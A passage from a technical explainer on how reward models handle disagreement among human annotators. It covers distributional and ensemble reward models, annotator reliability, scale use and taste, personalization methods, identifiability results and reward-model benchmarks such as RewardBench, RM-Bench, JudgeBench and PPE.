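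Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale of the means and spreads. Multiplying all the means and spreads by ten would turn most of the predicted ties in the table above into preferences for one response or the other, contradicting the labels. A fixed scale may be one reason their model did better than the version trained only on winners.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices among three responses can identify the means and correlations in a model with normally distributed scores, while pairwise choices can't. Researchers who break Community Alignment's best-of-four picks into separate comparisons lose some of this information. Larger choice sets still don't determine the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change any ranking.

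### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the unit by asking whether each response is above a low quality threshold and above a high one. Call the thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and suppose shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of annotators place the response above them. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points where $\Phi(z_1) = q_1$ and $\Phi(z_2) = q_2$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

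Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of annotators place a response above −1 and 50% place it above 1, then $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 1. If 98% place it above −1 and 50% still place it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the spread falls to about 1.

Existing preference datasets rarely have such labels, so the researchers took them from a Skywork reward model and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 acting as LLM judges. The researchers set the thresholds so that a quarter of responses fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one. Training combines the soft-label loss with a smaller loss for putting responses in the wrong group.

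These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Training | RewardBench, after MultiPref | PPE, after MultiPref | PPE Brier, after MultiPref | RewardBench, after HelpSteer2 | PPE, after HelpSteer2 | PPE Brier, after HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 0.275 | 85.1% | 60.0% | 0.235 |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 | 87.1% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
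| Mean and variance | 78.3% | 60.9% | 0.233 | 88.2% | 60.4% | 0.247 |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.228 | 88.0% | 61.5% | 0.230 |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 0.232 | 88.8% | 61.8% | 0.234 |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 0.230 | 87.6% | 61.3% | 0.229 |

The thresholds clearly improved RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref, but made almost no difference after training on HelpSteer2. On human preferences in PPE, they raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points over the mean-variance model, and the Brier scores stayed close to 0.25, the score for always guessing 50%. For a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, PPE accuracy fell from 59.3% with soft-label Bradley–Terry to 56.3% with one threshold source, even though thresholds raised its RewardBench accuracy by several points.

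### How much comes from the outside model?

Besides a unit, the outside models add information about quality. On its own, the Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above anything in the table. A reward model that learns which responses Skywork puts in the top and bottom quarters should improve even if its predicted spread is meaningless. None of the baselines received these labels, so a fairer test would also give them to a single-score model.

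DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% on RewardBench and 57.6% on PPE. The MultiPref model trained with its thresholds beat it on both, which is some evidence that the gain doesn't come only from copying DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Human preferences and outside labels may therefore complement each other, but the result still doesn't show that the thresholds helped by identifying the spread.

A deeper problem is that the threshold labels come from models and don't record how people would divide. The proof requires the share of annotators who would place a response above each threshold. But Skywork gives each response one fixed score, and the researchers ran the DeepSeek judges at a temperature of zero, which minimises random variation, so each response has only one answer per threshold. The spread that best fits these labels reflects how hard it is to predict the outside model's verdict from the text. The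 soft labels still carry information about human disagreement, so the two losses pull the same spread towards different quantities.

In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew the threshold labels from the same distributions as the preferences, and their method recovered both the means and the spreads. It outperformed the ordinary mean-variance model even when they corrupted 40% of the threshold labels. These results support the mathematics, but to get the same benefit with real annotators, builders would probably need several people to judge each response against the thresholds, or at least one human judgment on each of a very large number of responses.

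### Several reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a weighted ensemble of ordinary reward models. On any comparison, each model counts as a vote for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of votes for each response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

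Two members can reproduce every vote share in the earlier three-response example exactly. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. A single Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all of these shares exactly.

An ensemble doesn't need a member for every annotator. If it copies the preferences of $k$ annotators chosen at random, its expected squared error on a comparison is $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of all annotators who prefer the first response. This is never more than $1/(4k)$, so with 25 members the expected squared error is at most 0.01, a typical error of at most ten percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated, and that it can leave out members with extreme preferences with only a limited loss of calibration. But finding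 a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so they use an approximate method that adds one reward model at a time, trains it on the remaining error, and then refits all the weights.

One study trained ensembles of eight Llama-3-8B models on each of four datasets. On new prompts, two to four members were enough to get a lower squared error than any single model could achieve by putting all its weight on one response in every comparison. This limit doesn't apply to a soft-label Bradley–Terry model, which can predict a 75% share directly. The test therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels.

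The limit is also easy to beat when annotators are often divided. If the majority's share is $p$, a model that always picks the majority response has a squared error of $(1-p)^2$, while one that always predicts an even split has a squared error of $(p-0.5)^2$. The first error minus the second is $0.75 - p$, so the even split has a lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. In the versions that Halpern and colleagues used, the average majority was 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2. Two members that always disagreed with each other would have beaten the limit on both datasets, because together they predict an even split.

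The other two datasets are harder tests. The average majority is 76% in PersonalLLM, which uses ten reward models as annotators, and 84% in a set of human judgments of Reddit summaries. An even split would do worse than the single-model limit on both, so the ensembles must have learned something about which comparisons were divided. The evidence from people is limited, though, because the Reddit set has only 3,217 comparisons and covers summaries rather than chatbot answers.

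An ensemble can be well calibrated even if its members don't match real groups of annotators. Suppose half of annotators prefer short answers to long ones, and half prefer an informal tone to a formal one. These could be the same people, or the two halves might not overlap at all. If no comparison varies both length and tone, both populations produce the same vote shares, so ensembles that match either one are equally well calibrated. Telling the populations apart would require comparisons that vary both qualities, or records of which annotator gave each label.

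Developers could train a separate policy with each member of the ensemble, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample a policy according to the members' weights. Halpern and colleagues tested how much the members varied by comparing which of 100 responses to the same prompt each one scored highest. For a prompt asking for the most difficult sport, one member's top answer included base jumping and another's included chess. Such variety could be useful. However, an ensemble that matches pairwise vote shares won't necessarily match people's favourites among three or more answers.

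### Simulating disagreement

Few datasets have enough annotators per comparison to estimate vote shares well, so some researchers simulate annotators. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge comparisons as randomly chosen personas. They then trained smaller LLM judges to state the probability that an annotator would prefer response B to response A.

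Their best method needs only one label per comparison. The judge outputs a probability $p$ that the simulated annotator preferred B and receives a reward of $1 - (p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the annotator did prefer B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when $p$ equals the true share of annotators who prefer B, such as 0.7 if 70% do. The table shows the mean squared error between $p$ and the share of ten simulated votes for B on new comparisons.

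| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the untrained judge for a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Rescale the untrained judge's probabilities | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitate shares from 5,000 comparisons, ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons, one label each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Li and colleagues credit the larger variety of prompts for the last result, but the training method changed too. For Gemma, rescaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, was a strong alternative to reinforcement learning and took much less compute. Its expected calibration error was also slightly lower, at 0.083 against 0.088.

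The Gemma judge matched the majority label on 73.2% of 1,000 comparisons that three people had labelled, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That shows some transfer to human preferences, but a majority label can't show whether the judge correctly predicted how much people disagreed.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, trained an ordinary single-score model on simulated votes. They sampled ten judgments of each comparison from Llama-3-70B and used the margin loss, with a margin that runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Judgments sampled from one model may reflect only that model's uncertainty, and the researchers warn that synthetic judgments could misrepresent groups of people.

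As a test of the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 comparisons. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It stayed at 0.80 on questions with one correct answer. The improvement is small for a sample of 106 comparisons, and the human figures are guesses about other people's preferences rather than votes.

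## How can a reward model represent individual annotators and groups?

A reward model can represent individual annotators by learning something about each person as well as learning to score responses. The methods differ mainly in whether they model differences in people's reliability, use of the rating scale, or taste. Good evidence from real annotators supports correcting for use of the scale, but this correction almost never changes which response the reward model ranks higher. Models of taste can change the ranking, though much of the evidence for them comes from simulated users.

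The assumption determines what happens to dissent. Suppose Annotator 4 in the photosynthesis record consistently prefers short answers.

| Assumed difference | What the model learns about each annotator | Effect of Annotator 4's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How closely their labels follow a shared ranking | Their labels count for less |
| Use of the scale | How lenient they are and how widely they spread their ratings | None on the ranking |
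| Taste | Which group they belong to, or a description of what they like | Short answers score higher for them |

### Some annotators are more reliable than others

Reliability models assume that each comparison has one true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority label, and then repeats two steps, a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM):

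1. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how well their labels match the current answers.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks response A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is now

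$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

A majority vote would have chosen B.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to helpfulness labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It estimates how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference, so the model can detect annotators who report ties too often. It then trains chatbots on the inferred preferences and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators split. Scores improved in 32 of 36 benchmark results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. For a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7 to 46.6.

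Some of this gain may come from dropping contested comparisons rather than from estimating which annotators are reliable. Training excludes ties, and the method inferred a tie for 29% of MultiPref comparisons, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Dropping the comparisons that annotators had been least confident about, without estimating anyone's reliability, achieved about half of the full gain, with an Arena-Hard score of 45.2.

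The HelpSteer2 results are weak evidence about individuals because the dataset has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as an annotator, as if one person had given every first label and another every second label. But HelpSteer2 has extra labels where the first three annotators disagreed, so the later positions contain labels for harder comparisons. That alone could make some positions look less reliable than others.

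### Learning scores and reliability together

Dawid and Skene's method infers answers for existing items but doesn't learn to score new ones. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) used EM to estimate annotators' reliability together with a model that predicts preferences from the items' attributes. A simpler approach is to multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a personal factor $\alpha_k$ for annotator $k$:

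$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

If A scores two points higher than B, the factor has this effect:

| Factor | Probability of picking A | Type of annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model |
| 0.2 | 60% | Mostly guesses |
| 0 | 50% | Guesses |
| −1 | 12% | Usually picks the worse response |

Labels from an annotator with a negative factor are still useful, because their choice of B is evidence that A is better. A negative factor would suit someone who misread the instructions and marked the worse response each time.

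In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn the reward model and the factors in the same training run. Annotators don't have to judge the same comparisons, because the shared reward model connects their labels. However, reversing the sign of every score and every factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which of two opposite rankings is right. The method starts with all scores at zero and counts annotators equally at first, so the majority determines which ranking it learns.

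In simulations where most annotators were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also tested it on four simulated control tasks, but not on chatbot responses.

### When taste looks like carelessness

These models estimate reliability from how often an annotator agrees with the ranking that most annotators support, so someone with unusual taste can look careless. Suppose Annotator 4 always picks the shorter response, and the shared ranking favours the shorter response in 40% of comparisons, so the two agree 40% of the time. If every score difference is one point, Annotator 4's best-fitting reliability factor is $\log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$. The model would rate a perfectly consistent annotator as slightly less reliable than someone guessing at random, and count each of their votes for the shorter response as weak evidence for the longer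 one.

Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work in which the factor varies with context, so that a programmer could have a high factor on code and a low one on poetry. This handles differences in knowledge better, but it still assumes that each comparison has one right ranking. That assumption is reasonable for a factual question but much less so for a choice between two poems.

Imai and colleagues' MixDPO method treats sensitivity to a score difference as random and learns its distribution. It doesn't use annotators' identities or label anyone unreliable. For example, if half of choices had a sensitivity of 0.2 and half had a sensitivity of 2, a response scoring one point higher than the other would be chosen 72% of the time. Because sensitivity is always positive, the method can represent people who care more or less about the same difference, but not people who prefer opposite responses.

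Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on real annotators' choices from PRISM. Averaged across demographic groups, its preference margin was larger than ordinary DPO's. The margin is the gap between the log-probabilities the chatbot gives to the chosen and rejected responses. A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot matches more people's choices, because the margin can also grow when the chatbot becomes more confident overall.

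### Some annotators are more generous than others

An annotator who rates everything highly may have the same taste as a stricter one. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training, without changing the reward model. If the reward model gives a response a score of $r$, the predicted rating from annotator $j$ is

$$\text{rating}_j = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many rating points annotator $j$ adds for each extra point of reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ measures how lenient they are.

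Fitting a separate line to each person works badly when they have given only a few ratings, because chance has a large effect on the slope and offset. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all annotators, which statisticians call shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes between annotators, and $V$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate.

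Suppose the variance between annotators is 4 and the sampling variance is 12. The weight is $4/(4+12) = 0.25$. If the person's own slope is 9 and the average slope is 5, the shrunk slope is $0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 5 = 6$. With four times as many similar ratings, the sampling variance would fall to 3, the weight would rise to 0.57, and the shrunk slope would be about 7.3. The offset has its own weight, calculated in the same way.

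Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants, who had scored responses out of 100:

| Method | Typical error in points | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Preference accuracy was 68.34% both with one shared line and with shrunk personal lines. A personal line shifts and stretches someone's predicted ratings, which doesn't change their order unless the slope is negative, as it was for one participant.

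Most of the improvement came from learning how lenient each person was. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for shrunken slopes alone. The improvement from offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so most of the 8.6% improvement doesn't depend on predicting which responses people like.

PEBS is still useful for predicting ratings or comparing scores between people. It began to predict better than the shared line once a person had given about five ratings, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match it. But PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, so if members of a minority group give fewer ratings, their estimates will move further towards everyone else's.

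Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a clear relationship with people's slopes or offsets, and it explained under 2% of the variation in offsets. Slopes and offsets describe how people use the scale, so their tastes could still differ by group.

The improvement on PRISM held for three base reward models, but in a separate test the correction made predictions worse for some base models. Raj trained models to predict HelpSteer2's coherence ratings and then applied the same correction. Prediction error fell by 42% for a Phi-3 model but rose by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. When Raj trained the same base models on verbosity ratings instead, the correction reduced the error in predicting coherence by about 43% for all of them. The test shows that the correction can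 fail badly with some reward models, but it doesn't show that the correction fails for real annotators, because it grouped ratings by prompt instead of by annotator.

### Some annotators want different things

A mixture model represents taste by assuming a small number of groups, each with its own scoring function. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population and scores responses with $r_k$, then

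$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k w_k \, \sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big)$$

Several choices from the same person help identify their group. Suppose half of annotators prefer detailed answers, half prefer short ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. If someone picks the short answer in all of three comparisons, they belong to the short-answer group with probability $0.8^3 / (0.8^3 + 0.2^3) \approx 0.98$. If they pick it in only two of the three, the probability is 0.80. EM can alternate between estimating people's groups and updating each group's scoring function, much as it does for reliability.

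Mixtures can explain Annotator 4 without a negative factor or low accuracy, but somebody has to choose the number of groups. Too few groups put people with unusual tastes in the nearest large group, while too many leave little data for each scoring function.

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the fixed groups with a list of numbers describing each person, called a latent vector. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It works as follows:

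1. A language model converts several of the person's past comparisons into numbers.
2. An encoder combines these with the person's choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains that its output is a mean and a variance for the latent vector, so it also expresses uncertainty about the person's taste.
3. The reward model takes a vector $z$ drawn from this distribution, along with the prompt and response, and returns a score $r(x, y, z)$.

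Training optimizes the encoder and reward model to predict the person's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the latent vectors close to a standard distribution. A new person needs to answer only a few comparisons, and the reward model's weights stay the same.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed on the order of the middle two. The other datasets used UltraFeedback's ratings from GPT-4. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one, and a larger version had four users with different priorities. The table shows preference accuracy for reward models based on GPT-2:

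| Reward model | Pets, divergent pairs only | Two UltraFeedback users | Four UltraFeedback users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The single-score model failed with two UltraFeedback users because of the experiment's design. Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all users agreed or were indifferent, and no shared ranking can match more than half the choices of two equally common users who always disagree. The experiment shows that VPL can use a few answers to distinguish clearly different users. Real annotators agree on many comparisons and sometimes contradict themselves, so VPL would probably help less with them. Its lead over Bradley–Terry fell from 25 points with two users to 8 with four, some of whom agreed on some comparisons.

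Poddar and colleagues also found that the scale of the learned scores varied widely between users, which makes it hard to train a shared policy. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others, which is effectively a per-user average win rate between 0 and 1. The policy can then take the latent vector as an input and generate different responses for different users.

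Some comparisons reveal more about a user than others. A comparison between a clear answer and nonsense, for instance, would reveal almost nothing about the user's taste. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

*PAL* (2024), short for pluralistic alignment, represents each person as a blend of shared prototypes. The blend determines the person's ideal point, and the model predicts that they will prefer the response closer to it. For example, if the only dimension is length, with a short prototype at 0 and a detailed one at 10, someone who is 70% short and 30% detailed has an ideal point of 3. Two responses at 2 and 8 have squared distances of 1 and 25, so the model predicts that this person will prefer the shorter one. In practice, PAL learns the prototypes, the dimensions and each person's weights from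 people's choices.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that PAL can adapt to new people from only a few examples. However, PAL can only represent ideal points that are blends of the prototypes, because the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the one-dimensional example, nobody could have an ideal length above 10.

Some evidence from real annotators suggests that prototypes help. Raj reports that P-GenRM, another prototype-based method, predicted PRISM participants' scores more accurately than PEBS in a matched test, but P-GenRM requires extra computation for each prediction, whereas PEBS only applies a fitted line.

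### Reading taste from the prompt

Another approach puts a person's past choices into the model's input, and the model predicts their next choice without updating its weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that this can fail for new people even with unlimited examples. Their model averages the person's choices into a summary and applies a fixed linear map to estimate the person's taste. But how often a person chooses a response can't keep rising in proportion to the strength of their taste, because it can't exceed 100%.

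Suppose the responses in every pair differ by one unit of detail, and a person's taste for detail is how much higher the more detailed response scores for them. Someone with a taste of 1 chooses the detailed response 73% of the time, and someone with a taste of 4 chooses it 98% of the time. If each choice of the detailed response counts as +1 and each choice of the shorter one as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.96. A linear map that correctly converts 0.46 to 1 converts 0.96 to only 2.1, so the model would predict that the second person chooses the detailed response 89% of the time instead of 98%.

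Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer transformer can't adapt to unseen people from binary choices, a failure that comes from its linear map. Their conclusion that such adaptation is fundamentally impossible goes too far, because under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's taste from enough of their choices. The finding is a good reason to test in-context models on people with unusually strong tastes, but it doesn't rule the approach out. Sun and colleagues improved adaptation by adding response times, and tested this on simulated data and records of human decisions.

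### Why anonymous comparisons hide the groups

All these methods except MixDPO rely on knowing which labels came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices can't show why annotators split on a comparison. Three very different populations would all produce a 50–50 vote:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | "No preference", if offered |
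|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people the same question again separates the firm split from the other two populations, and offering a "no preference" option separates those two. Developers would want to treat the populations differently, by averaging out the noise, personalising the chatbot, or asking what the user wants.

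Saravanan and colleagues measure the lasting part of disagreement with $\tau$, the variance between people in their average choice, where one response counts as +1 and the other as −1. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the one in the shrinkage formula.) They prove that

$$\tau = 2 \times (\text{disagreement between people} - \text{disagreement with oneself})$$

If two people disagree 40% of the time and one person changes their own answer 32% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.16. If people split 50–50 and never changed their answers, $\tau$ would be 1. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given that person's taste. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more committed than they are, so the second judgment should come after a delay.

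The approach also needs many labels to give an answer for each comparison. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, using 512 anonymous labels per comparison plus up to 64 repeated pairs, far more than HelpSteer3-Preference has. Dataset builders could more realistically repeat a sample of comparisons to estimate the average amount of lasting disagreement.

The labels linked to one annotator can come from different comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most standard estimation methods can't recover the variance in annotators' score differences from anonymous data, but that pairs of labels from the same person are sufficient. If people who choose a short answer about photosynthesis also tend to choose a short answer about necklaces, their choices suggest a shared taste for short answers. PRISM therefore helps with modelling individuals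 even without overlapping comparisons.

Knowing how much tastes vary is not enough to identify the groups. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a result that finite pairwise data can't identify the full distribution of tastes, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue the same in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

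With full rankings, we can distinguish populations that look identical in anonymous pairwise comparisons. For example, half of one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while everyone in a second population ranks them at random. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous comparisons give the same results. But if each person ranks all three, the first population produces only two of the six possible orders, while the second produces all six equally often.

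A reward model can sometimes learn different annotators' preferences without knowing who gave each label, if it makes strong assumptions about them. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) showed this in a toy experiment with two simulated annotators. The model assumed that there were two annotators and correctly described how each made choices. Several comparisons together can reveal groups because two groups may produce vote shares that no single scoring function can fit. With real annotators, the same misfit could come from a third group or from people who don't choose the way the model assumes.

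### What response times add

Response times could reveal how strongly people prefer one option, even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. A larger difference in value makes the evidence build faster, so strong preferences usually lead to quicker decisions. The choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley–Terry model.

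In the earlier Pell Grant example, the choices alone narrowly favour leaving the grant information out. Under the drift-diffusion model, the 49 students who strongly wanted the information would tend to answer faster. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that quick choices count more, and prove that the weighted average converges to the population's true average preference. In the example, this weighting would favour including the grant information.

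The method recovers the average but does not identify the groups or show which one a new user belongs to. It also assumes that everyone has the same threshold for deciding, so a careful person who takes longer over every choice would seem to have weak preferences, and their opinion would count for less.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between rewards at different times, where it corrected a bias that remained when they used choices alone. The method is harder to apply to chatbot responses because reading takes time, and response times did poorly in Kaufmann and colleagues' MultiPref experiment. In a fairer test, researchers would record when annotators finish reading and when they choose, before asking them for anything else.

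## How are reward models tested, and what is a correct answer when annotators disagree?

Most reward-model benchmarks avoid disagreement by using only comparisons that have a right answer. A few use human votes, and on those even an ideal reward model scores below 100%, because no single choice can match two people who disagree. Benchmark scores predict fairly well which reward model will pick the best of several finished responses, but they poorly predict which one will train the best chatbot.

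### What counts as correct

Some benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check. To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, maths problems and coding problems several times each, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They decided against human votes because crowdworkers can miss errors in hard problems and choose whichever response is longer or sounds more plausible. They argue that a judge should check first whether a response attempts the task, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only if both responses pass. By this rule, if the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2" because it attempts an answer, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true.

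Other tests pair a correct answer with a version that contains a deliberate error. For factual questions, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both, and people checked them. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the incorrect one 4.47, and a longer version of the incorrect one 4.66. RM-Bench also has maths and code problems with verified answers, and safety prompts where the chatbot should clearly help or clearly refuse.

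A question on the same subject can also have no right answer. In one MultiPref comparison, the prompt was a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, and annotators disagreed about how technical the explanation should be.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against human votes. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors on responses from 20 chatbots. A reward model is correct if it scores the visitor's choice higher, and ties don't count. A separate part of PPE tests reward models against verified correctness instead of votes.

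The original *RewardBench* (2024) mixes these standards. It includes hand-checked preferences from older chatbot benchmarks, pairs of working and buggy programs, and requests that a chatbot should or shouldn't refuse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different check for each of six domains. For example, programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", while two language models have to agree on whether a response is factually accurate.

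| Benchmark | What makes a response correct | Size | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed | 2,985 comparisons | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Depends on the domain | 1,865 prompts, usually four responses each | 25% on most domains |
| RM-Bench | No planted error, a verified answer, or helping or refusing as appropriate | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | 50% |
| JudgeBench | A verified answer | 350 comparisons | 50% for reward models |
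| PPE preference | One visitor's vote | 16,038 comparisons | 50% |

JudgeBench shows LLM judges each pair twice, once in each order, and gives no credit if the two verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so LLM judges' scores aren't directly comparable with reward models'.

JudgeBench also has only 42 coding comparisons. The code-only HelpSteer3 model scored 54.8% on them, which is 23 correct answers, five fewer than the model trained on all the English data. A five-answer difference is weak evidence that training on coding style made the model worse at judging correctness.

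In JudgeBench and most of RM-Bench, the same chatbot wrote both responses, so reward models can't use the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM, where they learned to recognise popular chatbots by their style. PPE's votes compare responses from different chatbots, so a reward model can get many of them right just by recognising the better chatbot.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests reward models on prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3 for red, 2.5 for green and 1 for brown meet both conditions. Scores of 3, 1.5 and 1 meet only the first, because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown.

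Few people care whether a chatbot answers "red" or "green", so Ties doesn't test cases like the gold or silver necklace, where annotators preferred opposite responses. Malik and colleagues left out such cases deliberately, choosing to test accuracy partly because human preferences are subjective.

### Why RewardBench lost its value

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Some of those points may have come from quirks in the data. Wang and colleagues note that the correct maths answers appeared in a special box while the incorrect ones followed the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the right response from its formatting without checking the maths. GPT-4 also helped choose some of the right answers, which favoured reward models trained on its labels.

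In their paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues tested 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or had very similar training data, so the many high scores showed less independent progress than they seemed to.

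Reward models with similar RewardBench scores can score very differently on other tests. In the first two columns below, the older reward model ArmoRM and a small Skywork model have almost the same RewardBench score, but their scores differ widely on three of the other four tests.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM, 8B | Skywork-V2, 1.7B | GPT-4o as judge | Best Skywork-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 90.3 | 86.7 | 97.8 |
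| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 78.7 | 73.1 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 83.4 |
| PPE preference | 60.6 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 79.8 |

The scores in the last column were the highest among the reward models in that paper, but they date from July 2025, and newer models may have passed them. At the time, OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model already scored higher on JudgeBench, at 86.2. RM-Bench, introduced in 2024 as a harder test, was also close to saturation by then.

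### What style does to a reward model

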